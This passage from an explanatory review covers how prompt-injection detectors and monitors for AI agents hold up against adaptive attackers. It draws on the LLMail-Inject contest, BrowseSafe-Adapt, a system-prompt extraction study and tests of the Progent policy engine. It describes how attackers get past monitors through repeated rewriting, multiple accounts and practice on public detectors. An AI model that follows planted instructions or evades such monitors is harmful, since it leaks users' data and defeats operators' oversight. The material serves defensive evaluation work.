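The number of attempts and the amount of compute need separate limits, because some automated attackers first train a language model on earlier targets, and this training isn't counted as attempts. Damianakis and Psounis therefore compare attackers at equal compute. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker a large budget because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, not how much effort that takes.

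The definition of success matters because anyone can get past a monitor by asking for nothing harmful. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests detectors with four rewrites of each of 91 injections. Its main measure counts a rewrite only if it still works on the target model. Because it uses so few rewrites, the paper treats its results as a lower bound on what this kind of attack can achieve. Testers also have to say whether a success rate refers to attempts, tasks or attackers, since a rate of one success in 500 attempts may mean that every attacker eventually got through.

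Finally, the false-positive rate has to stay constant, or a developer could catch more of the new attacks by lowering the threshold. *PVDetector* (2026) sets every adjustable detector to a false-positive rate of at most 1% before comparing them. This check is rough because it uses only 100 harmless queries. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of harmless queries would still pass about a fifth of the time, by raising no more than one false alarm.

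### How retries add up

Suppose a monitor catches each attempt with probability $r$, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of $n$ attempts gets past it is

$$1 - r^n.$$

With $r = 0.95$ and $n = 50$, this is $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$.

| Chance of catching each attempt | At least one of 10 gets past | At least one of 50 gets past |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 92% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% |
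| 99.9% | 1% | 5% |

The result is very different if the operator shuts attackers out at the first detection. The attacker's first attempt must then get past the monitor, so the chance of success is at most 0.05, however many attempts the attacker planned. It may be lower, because an attempt that the monitor misses can still fail to mislead the agent. How an operator responds to a detection can therefore matter more than a few extra points of recall.

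Neither calculation describes real attacks exactly, because attempts are rarely independent. The error can go in either direction. If an attacker sends near-copies of one message, a monitor that catches the first will probably catch the rest. Some targets are also much harder than others. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. With independent attempts, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. These figures measure the model's own resistance, but the same arithmetic applies to a monitor. An attacker who learns between attempts shifts the error the other way, because each failure can make the next attempt more likely to work.

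Exclusion fails in more ways:

- Someone with 50 accounts has 50 first attempts, which brings the chance of getting past the monitor back to 92%. Linking accounts helps, although the six people who attacked Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor found ways to scatter the evidence.
- The author of a planted web page may have no account to close. An operator can block the page, but the author can publish another.
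- If the detector is publicly available, attackers can practise on their own copy and send only what already passes.
- If the monitor judges an action after the tool has run, the exclusion comes too late to stop the first success.

False alarms also limit how strict an operator can be. The retry formula applies to harmless users too. With a 5% false-positive rate per request and independent errors, blocking users at their first flag would shut out 92% of harmless users who make 50 requests. Keeping that share below 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per request.

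### An email contest with 839 participants

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collected attacks from people who knew what defenses they faced. In a public contest held in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, which included 208,095 distinct prompts.

Each submission was an email to a simulated user whose assistant could read and send mail. The user then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. To succeed, the email had to reach the assistant, pass the defence, and get the assistant to send a specified text to a specified address. At the hardest level, the assistant also had to include a profit forecast from another email, so the task was a small version of the salary theft.

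The organisers compared three detectors. Prompt Shield is a text classifier from Microsoft. TaskTracker compares the model's activations before and after it processes the email for signs that the model's task has changed. The third was a language model prompted to act as a judge. The contest also included spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and a combination of all the defences. The organisers set the classifiers to false-positive rates below 5%. Participants could read how each defence worked, learned which steps of each submission had succeeded, and faced no penalty for failed attempts.

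The table gives approximate results for the first round, leaving out the few emails that never reached the assistant.

| Outcome | Flagged by a detector | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that reached the assistant | 183,000 | 180,000 |
| Assistant called the mail tool | 34,000 | 7,200 |
| Assistant sent the right text to the right address | 21,400 | 3,000 |

About 24,400 emails made the assistant do exactly what the attacker wanted, but the detectors flagged 88% of them. Fewer than 1% of all submissions succeeded from start to finish. Overall, 19% of flagged emails triggered a tool call, compared with 4% of unflagged emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off, in which an email discreet enough to pass a detector is less likely to make the assistant act. Part of the difference may instead come from the levels protected only by spotlighting, which is meant to reduce tool calls. Those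 levels had no detector, so all their emails counted as unflagged.

The defences look weaker when results are counted by team. In the table below, the recall figures come from a later replay of the first-round attacks that had triggered a tool call. The share of teams is for the hardest level, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The last column is averaged across levels and includes only teams that eventually succeeded.

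| Detector | Recall on the collected attacks | Teams that got through | Submissions before the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.4% | 60.0% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 76.1% | 44.0% | 159 |
| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 31.8% | 506 |

The judge caught nearly every attack on the list, but almost a third of the teams that tried to beat it succeeded. One reason is that the successful teams kept trying, making about 500 submissions on average before one worked. The other is that the list includes attacks that participants wrote to get past other defences, so it doesn't measure how well the judge handles people who are trying to beat it specifically. Even with all the defences combined, one team in six got through at this level.

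Before the second round, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close variants of earlier attacks. Participants responded with new attacks, and the original text classifier caught only 42.5% of them. But TaskTracker's recall on them rose to 89.6% with the same underlying model, so they weren't harder for every detector. Nobody in this round beat the full combination of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. Several defences had changed at once, so we can't tell from the contest which change was responsible.

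The success rates are out of date because the two assistants ran on GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3, which newer models have since replaced. Abdelnabi and colleagues later tried the collected attacks on GPT-5, and 22.8% succeeded. They also had a language model write 500 new attacks based on the contest's techniques, and 2% of those worked on GPT-5.2. Neither test included a monitor, and nobody revised the attacks that failed, so the low figure for GPT-5.2 doesn't show how well that model would resist a persistent attacker.

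### Revising attacks found on real web pages

A newer test, BrowseSafe-Adapt, revises failed attacks. Chen and colleagues built it on their collection of instructions planted in web pages. It runs a browser agent on a page and checks whether the attacker's goal was met. If not, language models use a record of the run to rewrite the planted text, and the test repeats until an attack succeeds or 64 attempts have been made. Across seven agents with no monitor, the original instructions succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks. With revision, attacks succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%.

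Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, and most successful attacks on it only changed its answer to the user. When the attacker's goal required the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, its rate was 7.90%. Five of the seven agents failed on more than half of the tasks with this kind of goal, which is closer to the salary theft.

To find out how much a monitor helps, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and had their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, scan each page before the agent read it. If the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead of the page.

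| Result | No detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on the first attempt | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Within 64 attempts, goals that change something | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector caught 94.53% of the original attack pages. Against revised attacks, it reduced the eventual success rate by only about nine percentage points, while flagging 6.93% of clean pages. Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 were on pages the detector had passed. The other 14 succeeded even though it had blocked the page, in some cases because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the user's task.

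The attacker also learned quickly. If every attempt had kept the first attempt's 1.37% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded on about 10% of tasks within eight attempts, but it succeeded on 60%. Between the second and eighth attempts, each new attempt succeeded on an average of about 12% of the remaining tasks. Between the 17th and 64th, that average was little more than 1%. Feedback helped the attacker a great deal at first, but the tasks that remained were much harder.

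The test favors the attacker, who could watch the agent's whole run, restart from the same point and never be banned. An attacker who writes a real web page would seldom have any of these advantages. The detector raised the average number of attempts from 9.73 to 16.98, which would matter if the operator acted on the blocked ones. The test was also hard for the detector because Flash-Lite is one of the more easily misled agents in the study. A good detector combined with a more resistant agent remains untested.

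The detector reads pages, so an attacker can evade it just by changing the wording. A monitor that judges actions should be harder to evade this way. There is little evidence for this, though, because the adaptive test of AgentWatcher used a model that had no tools to misuse.

### The output filter with no recorded leaks

One published defence survived a long adaptive attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) reports results for nine defence configurations and more than 20,000 attacks. The researchers put three secrets, including a login token, in a model's instructions. An automated attacker then tried to extract them, sending ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds and using the replies to plan the next round.

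Every defence that relied on the model to protect its own secrets failed in under 300 rounds. Of the nine defences, the closest to an ordinary detector was an input filter that combined text patterns with a language-model classifier. It failed at round 39, after about 390 attacks. Some defences failed only after many rounds. One placed security rules before and after the user's message. It gave away only fragments of its instructions in 25 rounds but nearly everything by round 277, so a short test would have made it look safe.

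The only configurations that held were those with an output filter, which blocks any reply that contains text from the model's instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (They also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000.)

The count of zero leaks doesn't show that the secrets stayed secret, because the test looks for leaks in almost the same way as the filter does. It counts a leak when a reply contains an exact secret, the assistant's name, or seven or more consecutive words of the instructions, so it can find very little in a reply that has passed the filter. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the test would miss a secret that the model had reworded or encoded. The result does show that the attacker couldn't get exact text past the filter by persuasion, as it could with a model.

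The finding probably extends to other random keys if the agent copies them unchanged and the filter reads everything the agent sends out. The salary file is harder to protect, because an agent can paraphrase salaries and some recipients are entitled to them. The tested filter also read only replies to the user, whereas the agent would send the salary file through the mail tool. An operator could apply the same filter to tool arguments, but the study didn't test that. It also didn't test attacks through planted text or attacks that build up over several turns.

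The study also gives no false-positive rate, so it isn't clear how often the filter would block a harmless reply that repeats a phrase from the instructions. Most of its authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

### Testing defences that check actions outside the model

Policy engines that decide which tool calls to allow have a similar advantage over a model, since the text of an email can't change a fixed rule. Several engines stopped nearly all attacks in reported tests, but most of those tests used fixed benchmarks. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues proposed a protocol for testing these engines against attackers who know the rules.

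Under the protocol, the attacker may tailor planted text to the deployed checks, try to make the system treat untrusted data as trusted, persuade the user to approve a harmful action, or look for indirect ways to leak information. The tester reports how often attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how often the system asks the user for approval, and how much computing the defence adds. Approval requests matter because a defence can look strong by passing every difficult decision to a tired user.

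The first run tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. The checks are fixed, but a language model writes the permissions and can widen them during a task, so the adaptive attack was designed to mislead that model. The agent was a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, working on AgentDojo tasks in banking, Slack and an office workspace.

| Result, averaged over three runs | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
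|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that wording meant to look harmless to the permission-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow the attack's instructions, a trade-off similar to the one in the email contest. The low figure may therefore be due as much to the attack's weakness as to the defence.

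The researchers designed the attack with Progent in mind, but they used one handwritten template and didn't revise it after failures, so the attack was adaptive only in a limited sense and the run fell well short of their own protocol. The workspace tasks add nothing to the comparison, because no attack on them succeeded even without a defence. On the other two groups of tasks, about 39% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 6% succeeded with it, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 4% of cases.

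With Progent, the agent also completed 40% fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a security company that is building tools of this kind, and they call the results preliminary. Their hypothesis is still reasonable, because an attacker can only beat a fixed rule by reaching the goal through actions that the rule allows, which should be harder than finding words that a classifier misses. A proper test would need an attacker who keeps revising the attack, as in BrowseSafe-Adapt, and who tries to do harm using only permitted tools.

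### Two ways to read the results

These results support using detectors if the aim is fewer incidents. Most attackers won't make 500 attempts against one company, and the data-stealing injections Google found on public web pages were crude. In the email contest, detectors flagged 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, even though participants knew about the detectors. Nasr and colleagues, whose results are among the most discouraging for detectors, still consider them useful against unsophisticated attacks. Detectors also slow down more skilled attackers, and every failed attempt gives the operator another chance to notice the attack.

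The same results are a poor basis for a security guarantee. Blocking thousands of attempts is little comfort to a company whose salary file leaks once, and software can easily make that many attempts. Passing a test shows only that the testers failed to break the defence with the time and methods they had. Damianakis and Psounis say that results from a permissive test like theirs neither estimate the risk from real attackers nor set an upper limit on it.

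How far these readings differ depends partly on the effect of excluding attackers after one detection, which none of these tests measured. Researchers could get a first estimate by counting the teams that succeeded before any detector flagged them, using the data that Abdelnabi and colleagues released, which record the team, time and outcome of each submission. The estimate would be imperfect because people who knew that one detection would end their attempt would prepare more carefully.
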